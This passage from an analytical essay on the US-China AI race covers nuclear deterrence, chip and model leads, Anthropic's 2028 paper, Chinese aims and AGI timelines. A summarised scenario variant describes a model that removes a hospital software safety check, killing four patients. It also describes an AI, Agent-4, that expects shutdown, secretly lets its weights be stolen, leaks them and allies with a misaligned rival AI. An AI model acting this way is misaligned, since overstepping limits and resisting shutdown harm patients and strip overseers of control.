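Winter-Levy and Lalwani think an attacker would still face too much uncertainty. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are getting noisier, and a country can hide its submarines among decoys that play recordings of submarine noise. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could lose several cities. An attacker with an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines would find all ten only about 60 per cent of the time.

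Missile trucks can hide under bridges and netting, and a government worried about losing them could build dummies or drive the real ones faster. None of this requires advanced AI. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and would survive a direct nuclear hit. Hackers might delay an order to retaliate, but they could not safely rehearse on the real network, because the target might mistake a rehearsal for the start of an attack. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

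AI can also help the side that is trying to hide. Lalwani cites work by Edward Geist of RAND on using AI to deceive an enemy's sensors. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) includes deception among the uses of AI it recommends to the American armed forces.

The sceptical case is weaker if an attacker would accept some retaliation. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who thinks this way might threaten war more readily if an AI could find 90 per cent of the enemy's missiles. Winter-Levy reports that most academic strategists disagree, because the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating.

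Speed could also undermine the countermeasures. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened country adapts. For part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines while the Soviet navy was slow to respond, but the United States never came close to finding them all. Pimpale's satellites and interceptors would take years to build, and the other side would see it happening. An AI that found missile trucks in pictures a government already had would need no construction and might stay secret. This is the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to threaten a nuclear power.

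Even then, a government would have to decide whether to act. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Acting on that claim would mean risking the country on a capability that nobody could test. A lead of a few months might therefore give a government a new option without making it safe to use. Neither Lalwani nor Winter-Levy rules out that a very fast takeoff would change this judgement.

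### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI will take a long time to transform the world. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to do so. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of turning them into products and the still slower work of getting organisations to change. The delays are longest where mistakes are dangerous, and a failed nuclear attack would be among the most dangerous mistakes. They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to affect the world, which depends on much more than intelligence.

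*AI 2027* contains two replies. The first is that an intelligence explosion can happen without customers. OpenBrain uses its models on its own research and keeps the best ones to itself, so it doesn't matter how slowly hospitals or banks adopt them. The second is that a superintelligence would speed up adoption. It directs construction workers through their phones and advises the officials who would otherwise slow it down, and two frightened governments want it to succeed. The scenario still includes some bureaucratic delay, since in late 2026 the Pentagon's procurement rules slow its integration of OpenBrain's models.

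The first reply is strong, and events in 2026 support it. At the start of the year, the typical OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents, but by August was using more than $600 worth a day. An AI laboratory can evidently reorganise its work within months when its staff understand the tool and can use it without asking permission.

The second reply has much less evidence behind it. The United States plans a constellation of radar satellites of the kind Pimpale describes, and will launch the first in 2028. Better AI might shorten the next such programme, but an armed force still has to launch the satellites, work out how to use their data and train people to trust it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI will eventually do these slow jobs itself. If it does, Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparisons become much weaker, because people had to do all the reorganising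 in those cases. If people still have to do the testing and approval, a two-month lead will usually run out before anyone can use it.

### When governments believe it anyway

On present evidence, a lead of a few months would decide little. It could decide a great deal if AI sped up AI research as much as it does in *AI 2027*, research did not soon run into limits, and the leading country found a fast way to disarm its rival. Governments will have to act before anyone knows whether these conditions hold.

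The attack calculation in the section on sabotage uses a government's estimate of the danger, which may be wrong. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, studies what could tempt a state to go to war over AGI. The newsletter Import AI quotes their finding that the odds of attack are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the advantage to last. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* assume nearly the same things about AGI.

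A false belief could do damage even if nobody attacked. RAND held workshops on AI and nuclear war in 2017 and concluded that even a modest improvement in tracking missiles could undermine a state's sense of security (Government Executive, 2018). Suppose Chinese leaders suspect that an American AI has found their missile trucks. They cannot check, because software that reads satellite pictures leaves no visible trace. They might send the trucks out at higher speed, let junior officers order a launch, or prepare to fire on the first warning of an attack. Each of these steps protects China against an American first strike but makes an accidental war more likely. American officials would see the trucks moving and might conclude that China was preparing to attack.

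The US government could be just as unsure about its own position. In *Infinite Potential*, a RAND exercise that imagined rival American and Chinese AGI projects, participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gave a lasting advantage to whoever got it first. Lalwani's advice would be easier to carry out, and officials could start now. She wants them to take care when they talk about the need to be first to a wonder weapon, because such talk could push rivals into a costly nuclear competition.

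## How large the American lead is assumed to be

The scenarios give very different figures for the American lead. In *AI 2027*, China is two months behind when the American committee votes. Aschenbrenner hoped for a lead of two years. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, wrote in May 2026 that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. These figures are hard to compare because a country can be far ahead in chips but only slightly ahead in models.

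### Five times the chips, a few months' lead

In the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the *AI 2027* team responds to readers who thought it had underrated China. The team estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent, and it expects little change through 2027. The 500 machines in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) are split between the two countries in the same proportions.

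The team expects the United States to lead by only three to six months, even with five times China's compute, because American companies do not pool their chips. It estimates that Google has about 15 per cent of the world total, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. If Beijing gathered two-thirds of China's chips into one project, that project would have 10 per cent of the world's chips, against 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company, so the American advantage between projects would be at most two to one, rather than the five to one between the countries.

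*AI 2027* gives similar proportions for August 2027. China has 10 per cent of the world's compute, OpenBrain has 20 and all American companies together have 70. The White House's plan to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres matters because it would raise the company's share to 50 per cent.

The team expects neither country to get far ahead in algorithms, because researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and anyone can learn a good deal about a rival's model by using it. China might have two to four times as much research talent, but the team thinks this would barely matter while chips are short. It calculates that a thousand times more talent would speed up research only 25-fold. This is weaker evidence than the team suggests, because if smaller increases followed the same curve, four times the talent could still make research nearly twice as fast.

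Aschenbrenner thought the American lead was much less secure, because of stolen algorithms and China's speed at building power stations. The *AI 2027* team expects electricity to matter little before 2029, because a country needs power only for the chips it has. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, for example, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

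### Anthropic's two futures

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents the size of the lead as something Washington can still decide. The paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls (The Decoder, *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, 2026).

Anthropic believes that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips. It says they keep up partly by smuggling American chips into China or renting them in foreign data centres. Renting is possible because American law controls the sale of chips but not their use from abroad. They also rely on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Anthropic accuses them of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect those answers.

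In Anthropic's preferred scenario, Washington has closed off both methods by 2028. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a breakthrough that year, China has nothing like it until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to write the rules for AI and fix weaknesses in their computer networks. Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies, and the United States gains bargaining power with Beijing over AI governance and trade.

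In the other future, Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes its controls, and Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. Beijing puts its models to use faster in the economy and the armed forces, which shifts the balance of power towards China. Chinese hackers gain access to critical systems in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI to poorer countries from data centres full of older chips, which China can spare because it meets some of its own needs with American chips.

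Neither future includes a war or an AI that escapes human control. Anthropic describes a contest with no end point, so its argument does not require a decisive advantage. The argument holds only if armed forces adopt new models quickly, and Anthropic thinks a government could field a new capability "in weeks, not years".

Anthropic recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, more money for enforcement, and an end to the foreign data centre loophole. It suggests that Congress clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, and it wants the government to promote American AI abroad. It also argues that a close race would be less safe, because companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments might hesitate to regulate. It adds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

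### The company's interest and its critics

These measures would weaken Anthropic's competitors. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, compared the paper to a lobbying document and noted that Anthropic's models cost dozens of times as much to use as DeepSeek's. Anthropic also has a great deal of money at stake. It was worth $965 billion when it filed to go public in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). But the newspaper has an interest too, and it did not address whether the proposals were sound.

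Some American critics were also suspicious. The Daily Wire's opinion piece *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers* agreed that America must beat China but objected to leaving the strategy to one company. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives spent years promoting the idea of a race. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, soon to be a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the AI War".

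A commercial motive does not make Anthropic's claims false, and its warnings can also hurt its sales. In June 2026 Washington barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models. Critics partly blamed Anthropic's own talk of danger for the ban, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, challenged the argument itself in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. He bases this on a study of more than ten general-purpose technologies. He adds that electricity changed armed forces mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American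 rate. This doubt about adoption most weakens Anthropic's darker future, in which China gains ground by adopting AI faster rather than by having better models.

Ding is less convincing on dates. He mocks the company for moving its forecast of transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, but the change is small, and OpenAI's research agents improved quickly during 2026. He also questions whether a large American lead would make AI safer, citing Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more competitors can sometimes reduce the risk. But that finding is about the number of teams, and their result on the size of a known lead supports Anthropic.

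### Three American companies a month apart

Anthropic's preferred future has a weakness that Ding does not mention. Several American companies are at the frontier in it, so a company's lead over its nearest rival may be much smaller than the country's lead over China. A company that is one month ahead of a domestic competitor and needs three months to test a suspect model will end up two months behind, even if China is two years behind them both. None of Anthropic's three main recommendations would slow all the companies down together, although Anthropic suggested in June that a slowdown might help if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it.

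In a variant of *AI 2027* by the AI Futures Project, two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are one month behind OpenBrain. All three need money to keep expanding, so they sell powerful models early. One of NeuroMorph's models updates the software that dispenses medicine in a group of hospitals. To make the software faster, the model removes a safety check, and four patients die. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 4 to 9 per cent, while OpenBrain stays at 3. Competition makes the companies less careful, but the early sales also let the public and Congress see what the models can do. When evidence against OpenBrain's Agent-4 leaks in October, the government reacts more forcefully than it would have otherwise.

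The domestic rivalry also affects the race with China. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights. The copy allies with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, and helps improve it. The President then orders OpenBrain to turn off Agent-4, which leaves the United States without its most capable model after China has already learned from it. By early November, China is ahead. The President responds by selling most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, whose model seems more trustworthy.

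Agent-4 then leaks its own weights and offers its services to governments that fear American domination. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, Iran, Brazil and India. Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States agrees to a treaty that at first shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute. Kokotajlo found these events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things often happen in the team's tabletop exercises.

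The story has more coincidences than *AI 2027*, but it makes a believable case that an American lead that exists mainly in one company's model can disappear if that model is stolen or turns out to be unsafe. A second American company close behind makes it easier to give up the unsafe model, because the government has a replacement.

### Compute and chips in late 2026

*AI 2027* forecast the US and Chinese shares of compute well. Estimates of China's share differ mostly in what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves out smuggled chips and compute rented abroad, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both.

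| Estimate | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, forecast for August 2027 | 70% | 10% |
| Epoch AI, where chips since 2022 have ended up | 72% | About 10% |
| Epoch AI, ownership at the end of 2025 | Over 70% (five largest owners) | Just over 5% |
| ChinaTalk, with smuggled and rented chips | Not given | About 12% |

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, though the true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One sign of smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

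China cannot yet replace these chips with its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Measured in computing power, Huawei's output will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips are much more powerful. Huawei's main difficulty is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. If it used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. These estimates support Anthropic's claim that the gap in compute is widening.

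American policy could narrow the lead again. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China could significantly erode the American advantage. Washington approved sales to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, but Chinese regulators had not cleared them, according to the news site Forkast.

### How far behind are the models?

The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller and harder to measure. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July, beat the newest American models in one set of coding tests. On broader tests it trailed only two recent American models, and Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's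 *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that part of the disagreement comes from how the lead is measured. Suppose the best American model scored 50 in January, a new one scored 60 in July, and a Chinese model scored 55 in October. The Chinese model is nine months behind if the gap is counted from the January model, three if it is counted from the July model, and six if it is counted from the point where a line drawn through the American scores reaches 55.

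The gap also depends on the task. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found K3 well behind the best models at hacking. UK AISI had earlier estimated the gap for open models, whose weights anyone can download, at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

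Most of these figures are close to the three to six months that *AI 2027* predicted, but its explanation fits less well. It expected China to keep up by pooling its chips, whereas Epoch AI still counts six leading Chinese AI companies, each with its own business. Anthropic would attribute China's progress to distillation and American chips, while *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland institute BOFIT, gives more weight to the companies' own innovations. If Anthropic is right, stricter enforcement would widen the gap in models, but it would widen it much less if Chinese companies mostly found better methods themselves.

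Public tests may also understate the American lead. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April, and in *AI 2027* the lead that matters is in the models companies use internally.

American use of Chinese open models complicates the idea of two separate national efforts. Ding points out that the American search company Perplexity lets subscribers use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and used to offer a version of a DeepSeek model with the censorship trained out. In *AI 2027*, China has to steal the weights of American models, but Chinese companies have been publishing the weights of their own models, which gives up any lead that secrecy would have protected. Anthropic argues that businesses still mostly prefer closed American models and that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private.

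### Narrow leads and growing leads

A narrow lead discourages caution, as the committee's debate in *AI 2027* illustrates. Anthropic proposes widening it. But in *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan when they see the American lead growing. The lead is also wide and growing in Anthropic's preferred future, yet Beijing's most drastic response is to spend more on its chip industry. Anthropic calls the American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression". This may be true once the advantage exists, but while it is forming, China would have the motive to attack that Katzke and Futerman describe.

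The effect on Taiwan is a particular problem for advocates of export controls. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy as a whole is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in chip supplies as that of the United States, which gives China a strong reason to leave the island's factories alone. But the United States is more exposed when it comes to the most advanced AI chips, because American companies depend on Taiwan for them and the controls already deny China most of those made there. A Chinese government that feared permanent inferiority in AI might care more about those chips than about the wider economic damage.

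How fast the lead grows may matter more to China than its size. A government that expects to go from eight months behind to 24 within two years has a reason to act soon, or to bargain while it still has something to offer, but a steady eight-month gap would give it no particular deadline. The gap in chips is now widening, while the gap in models has, on some measures, narrowed. Chinese leaders who judge the race by chips could therefore conclude that their position will get worse, while those who judge it by models have little cause for alarm.

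## What Chinese leaders are assumed to want

Beijing might respond to a growing American lead by attacking, bargaining or carrying on as before. How believable each response seems depends on what Chinese leaders want, and the main scenarios and strategy papers, all by writers based in the United States, give them different aims.

### Four versions of Beijing

Aschenbrenner assumes that the Communist Party would use superintelligence to dominate. Rendall and colleagues consider his fear of permanent totalitarian rule reasonable, because superintelligence could greatly increase a government's powers of coercion and manipulation. They are less persuaded by his plan, which requires the United States to win the race without provoking a preventive war, then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. For this to work, the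 Party must be ambitious enough to seek control of the world but cautious enough to accept terms once it is losing. Chinese leaders could fit this description, but Aschenbrenner gives little reason to expect that they would.

In *AI 2027*, China's aims change. Its government is reluctant at first and commits to AGI only in mid-2026. It then turns to theft and, once it has fallen behind, asks for a treaty. By then its motives look mostly defensive, although *AI 2027* also assumes that China was preparing to invade Taiwan anyway.

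Hendrycks and colleagues assume that China would act as any other state would, threatening sabotage because a rival's superintelligence would endanger its survival. To illustrate how much risk a frightened government might accept, they cite the American Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and suggest that officials in an AI race might likewise accept a double-digit risk of losing control. An advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on who rules in Beijing, but it does assume that China's rulers regard superintelligence as a real prospect.

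In *Plan A*, China accepts a tie partly because it is losing, as Astral Codex Ten explains. China would have less reason to accept one if it caught up, though Washington might then be keener on a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Beijing might prefer weaker AI under its own control to better AI under a shared regime. This is a serious objection, since a government that has spent years trying to free itself from American chips would have to accept chips that stop working without regular American messages. Friedman also cites the AI Futures Project's own estimate of a roughly 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly impaired within ten years.

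Other treaty proposals have the same difficulty. *Local detours on a narrow path* concludes that *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would probably struggle in China because the plan makes unrealistic assumptions about how one-party states work.

### One export ban, several plots

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a crisis set in 2026. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

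The ban had this effect because both teams believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain unimaginable power. With a different Chinese aim, the same ban could have started a different story:

| What Beijing mainly wants | Plausible response to the ban |
|---|---|
| To dominate through superintelligence | Steal American models and pour money into Chinese chips |
| To survive a rival's superintelligence | Sabotage American data centres or act against Taiwan |
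| To avoid losing a race it thinks dangerous for everyone | Propose a treaty |
| To modernise its economy | Retaliate in trade and make do with weaker chips |

The first three responses all appear in *AI 2027* when the White House tightens its chip controls in August 2027. The scenario could have moved from the same starting point to a war or an early treaty by having a different faction win the argument in Beijing or having Washington accept the offer.

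In the last row, leaders do not believe that superintelligence is coming, which makes for a much less dramatic scenario. In the starting case in the section on sabotage, an attack prevented an expected loss of 30 and caused a loss of 20. If Chinese leaders think there is only a one-in-five chance that the American project will produce superintelligence, the expected loss that an attack prevents falls to 6, and attacking makes no sense. With these numbers, they would have to be more than two-thirds sure that the project would succeed before an attack was worthwhile.

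A government sceptical of superintelligence would also have little reason to take great risks to steal model weights or to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Evidence that Beijing does not take superintelligence seriously therefore makes both war and *Plan A* less likely.

### What the government has published

In August 2025 China's State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy to spread AI quickly through six areas, from scientific research to government. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the policy aims to have AI applications in use across 90 per cent of large parts of the economy within five years. Carnegie compares this to the mid-2010s, when China transformed its digital economy by spreading internet applications. The policy is mainly about using AI in factories and public services, and China could carry it out without building AGI.

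The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 continues in this direction. Shortly before the plan was adopted, Arcesati wrote in *China's next five-year bet* that she expected heavy investment in robots, humanoids and brain-computer interfaces, as well as AI in every sector of the "real economy". She adds that the Party considers AI unlike any other general-purpose technology. Party leaders evidently think AI is extremely important, but that does not mean they expect an intelligence explosion.

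In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing risks. The phrase is the usual Chinese for "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. The statement can therefore be read as evidence that Beijing is racing to build AGI or as a reference to systems like ChatGPT.

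In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, and its premier proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI. An Atlantic Council analysis, summarised by Longterm Wiki, contrasts the Chinese plan with the American plan of the same month, which focused on domestic innovation and technology exports. China's proposals are consistent with *Plan A*, which portrays China as a wary partner. But a government that wanted to slow a leading rival or gain influence over international rules could also make these proposals, so they are weak evidence of whether China would accept intrusive inspections.

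There is better evidence that officials worry about losing control of AI. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, finds that officials in both countries fear highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. A framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has a separate tier for advanced systems, with a threshold near 10^26 operations, about the same figure South Korea uses. This gives negotiators some common ground on which systems to discuss, but the two governments could still disagree about who should stop first, even if they share the same fear.

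### What the companies want

Some Chinese companies are openly trying to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese technology publication 36Kr in 2024 that this was his company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and described AGI as a step towards superintelligence.

With these ambitions, Chinese companies could bring the country close to AGI without its leaders deciding to race. The ambitions do not show that the Party shares them, just as OpenAI's plans in 2020 did not show what the White House wanted. A separate Carnegie Endowment commentary (January 2025) discussed safety promises by DeepSeek and other Chinese firms alongside the 2024 Seoul commitments, which encouraged developers to identify red lines for dangerous capabilities. Companies can easily make such promises, but those in both countries would struggle to keep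 them if a competitor were about to overtake them.

### Is the race a fiction?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned in 2018 that talk of a race might help to start one, argued in 2025 that the race between the United States and China was largely an American invention. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he accepts that the two countries compete over AI but says that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He finds the stronger versions of the race story almost exclusively in the West, where many of their promoters stand to gain from investment or looser regulation. He thinks the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

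Transformer's account of how technology executives promoted the race draws largely on a later paper he co-wrote. It quotes Marc Andreessen, who, in an essay opposing safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI.

Other writers agree with much of this. The Wire China calls the AGI race a powerful but misleading narrative. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its own chip controls, which would be strange if it were in a desperate race. *Against racing to AGI* also denies that a race to AGI has begun, but it shares two authors with Rendall and colleagues' paper, so it adds little independent support.

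The main reply is that leaders' intentions can change quickly. Stalin's wartime atomic project was small, but two weeks after Hiroshima he set up a committee with sweeping powers to speed it up, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. A frightening demonstration of American AI could have a similar effect in Beijing. In the attack calculation, an attack becomes worthwhile if the demonstration raises Chinese leaders' confidence in superintelligence from 20 to 70 per cent. *AI 2027* relies on Chinese leaders changing their minds in this way, so their calm in 2025 does not refute it.

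Chinese leaders can also hide their intentions. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. This could indicate a secret programme or just a precaution against spies and arrests.

A large secret AGI programme would need a big share of China's scarce chips, yet the country's leading AI companies still run separate businesses, and regulators have been slow to approve imports of American chips. The available evidence therefore suggests that China is not currently in a national race for AGI, but it tells us much less about what Chinese leaders would do after a shock. American policy could cause such a shock. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is racing.

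### How Chinese readers received *AI 2027*

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines one mainstream news article, one forum discussion, two videos and five blog or social media posts. Most of these nine items were published between 4 and 7 April 2025, just after AI 2027 came out. The researchers found them by searching Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs, and by using an AI research tool.

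Many of the items left out the race between the United States and China. The news article, published on the widely read sites Sina Finance and The Paper, removed every reference to China from its timeline. One of the videos, an excerpt from a long interview with Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, ended before the part about racing China. A blogger on Tencent News left out the rivalry but kept the line about China waking up to AGI in mid-2026, and joked that China had woken up ahead of schedule.

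Other writers were less cautious. One discussed the theft of the model and even Taiwan in a post that called the scenario science fiction, and another used the nickname "East Big" for China. The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where a thread had more than 155,000 views. Several contributors complained that the scenario was biased against China, and some suspected that it was meant to influence American policy.

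The researchers suggest watching censorship for signs of what Beijing thinks about AGI. The *AI 2027* website was accessible in China without special software, even though the Party falls from power in one of its endings. If the government saw AGI as a security matter, they would expect it to block such forecasts more consistently and promote an official line. But they note that most of the items had very few readers, which may be why censors ignored them. Cautious writers and editors probably made the cuts for fear of trouble, so the cuts reveal little about the leadership's plans for AI.

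Nine items are too few to provide much more than anecdotal evidence. By the researchers' descriptions, four of the nine omitted the rivalry. In a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 14 and 79 per cent. But the nine were not randomly sampled, and nearly all date from the first few days, before anyone had time to write a considered response. There was also no comparison group, though a commenter proposed doing the same analysis for Western media, which would show whether American writers also skipped the geopolitics in favour of the technology.

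Chinese scholars have responded to the American debate more directly. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, writing before President Trump's visit to China, objected that the language of winning the race now dominates many policy discussions in Washington. She described AI as one of the few areas where the two countries could still cooperate meaningfully, and said they urgently needed to do so.

Anthropic has suggested a pause that would apply to leading laboratories in several countries, provided that someone could verify it. According to an analysis from Fudan University, such a pause would need both the United States and China. The analysis describes the proposal as part of the company's long-term strategy, along with its defence work and lobbying.

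## How the story changes if AGI arrives later

Even if China's leaders are not racing towards AGI in 2026, they could be by 2035. By then China may be making its own advanced chips, the United States will have held two more presidential elections, and inspectors may have equipment that does not exist yet. When people predict that AI will take longer than expected, they may mean that AGI will arrive later or that the step from AGI to superintelligence will take longer. Later arrival gives governments more years before the crisis begins, but the crisis could still unfold quickly unless that step also takes longer.

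| | Fast takeoff (months) | Slow takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival (before 2030) | Unprepared governments have a few months to decide whether to steal, attack, negotiate or trust their AI | A long contest over chips, factories and influence, in which neither state is suddenly about to lose |
| Late arrival (2030 or after) | The same sudden crisis, between states with more chips and more AI in their armed forces | An industrial race that becomes dangerous when one state is about to overtake the other |

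*AI 2027* belongs in the top left cell. The bottom left cell, where AGI arrives later, may be no safer, although many people would feel safer there. In the bargaining example in the section on sabotage, one state attacked because AI was about to raise its rival's chance of winning a war from 50 to 90 per cent. If that increase takes six months, it is as frightening in 2037 as in 2027. Spread over ten years, it is an average of four percentage points a year, which is small enough for the two states to keep adjusting their bargain.

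### The argument over the date

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both predicted AGI in 2027, and critics attacked the date from the start. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) accused Aschenbrenner of making several leaps of faith. Kannegieter argued that language models could not reason about unfamiliar problems, that good public training data might run out by about 2028, and that nobody knew how to stop models from inventing facts. This evidence came from mid-2024 models and quickly became outdated. Kannegieter thought that automating AI research would require a kind of reasoning that language models lacked, but OpenAI's agents now complete nearly half of the shorter research tasks its researchers give them.

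His argument about policy has lasted better. If leaders think the contest will be over in three years, they can justify almost anything, including nationalising the laboratories and shutting out foreign researchers. He compares this to the Cold War domino theory, which helped lead the United States into Vietnam. Another decade would leave time for safety research and for governments to build some trust. Even then, AGI would come much sooner than most AI researchers expected when surveyed. They gave even odds that AI would automate complex work such as their own by 2060.

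However, leaders act on the date they expect, which may be wrong. If officials believe for ten years running that AGI is three years away, they will spend the decade in the desperation that Kannegieter feared. If they believe it is far off and it then arrives suddenly, they will have wasted the time they had.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. Part of the model extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. One version assumed that each doubling of this length would take 10 per cent less time than the one before, which makes the curve reach infinity by a fixed date. If the first doubling took six months, AI could handle tasks of any length within five years, whether it started with tasks of a minute or an hour. titotal objected that the result depended much more on the assumed shape of the curve than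 on the data. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the corrections and revised the model, but still expected the trend to speed up. The team responded to the complaint that people were basing life decisions on a poor model by saying that everyone has to act on some guess about when AGI will come.

The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but never said that AGI would probably exist by then. The forecasters' medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were later. For example, a forecaster might give AGI an 8 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 12 per cent in 2029, and spread the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year would be 2027, but the combined chance would not pass 50 per cent until 2029.

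Eli Lifland said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline in AI 2027 was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and some of his colleagues expected AGI in the early 2030s. In November 2025, his estimate was around 2030. News articles treated the changes as a retreat. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that their estimates had moved gradually.

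In 2026 the forecasts moved back towards earlier dates. The team now tracks a milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), published after *AI 2040*, shortened the forecasts slightly further, and the team felt somewhat more confident in them because it had improved its model and evidence.

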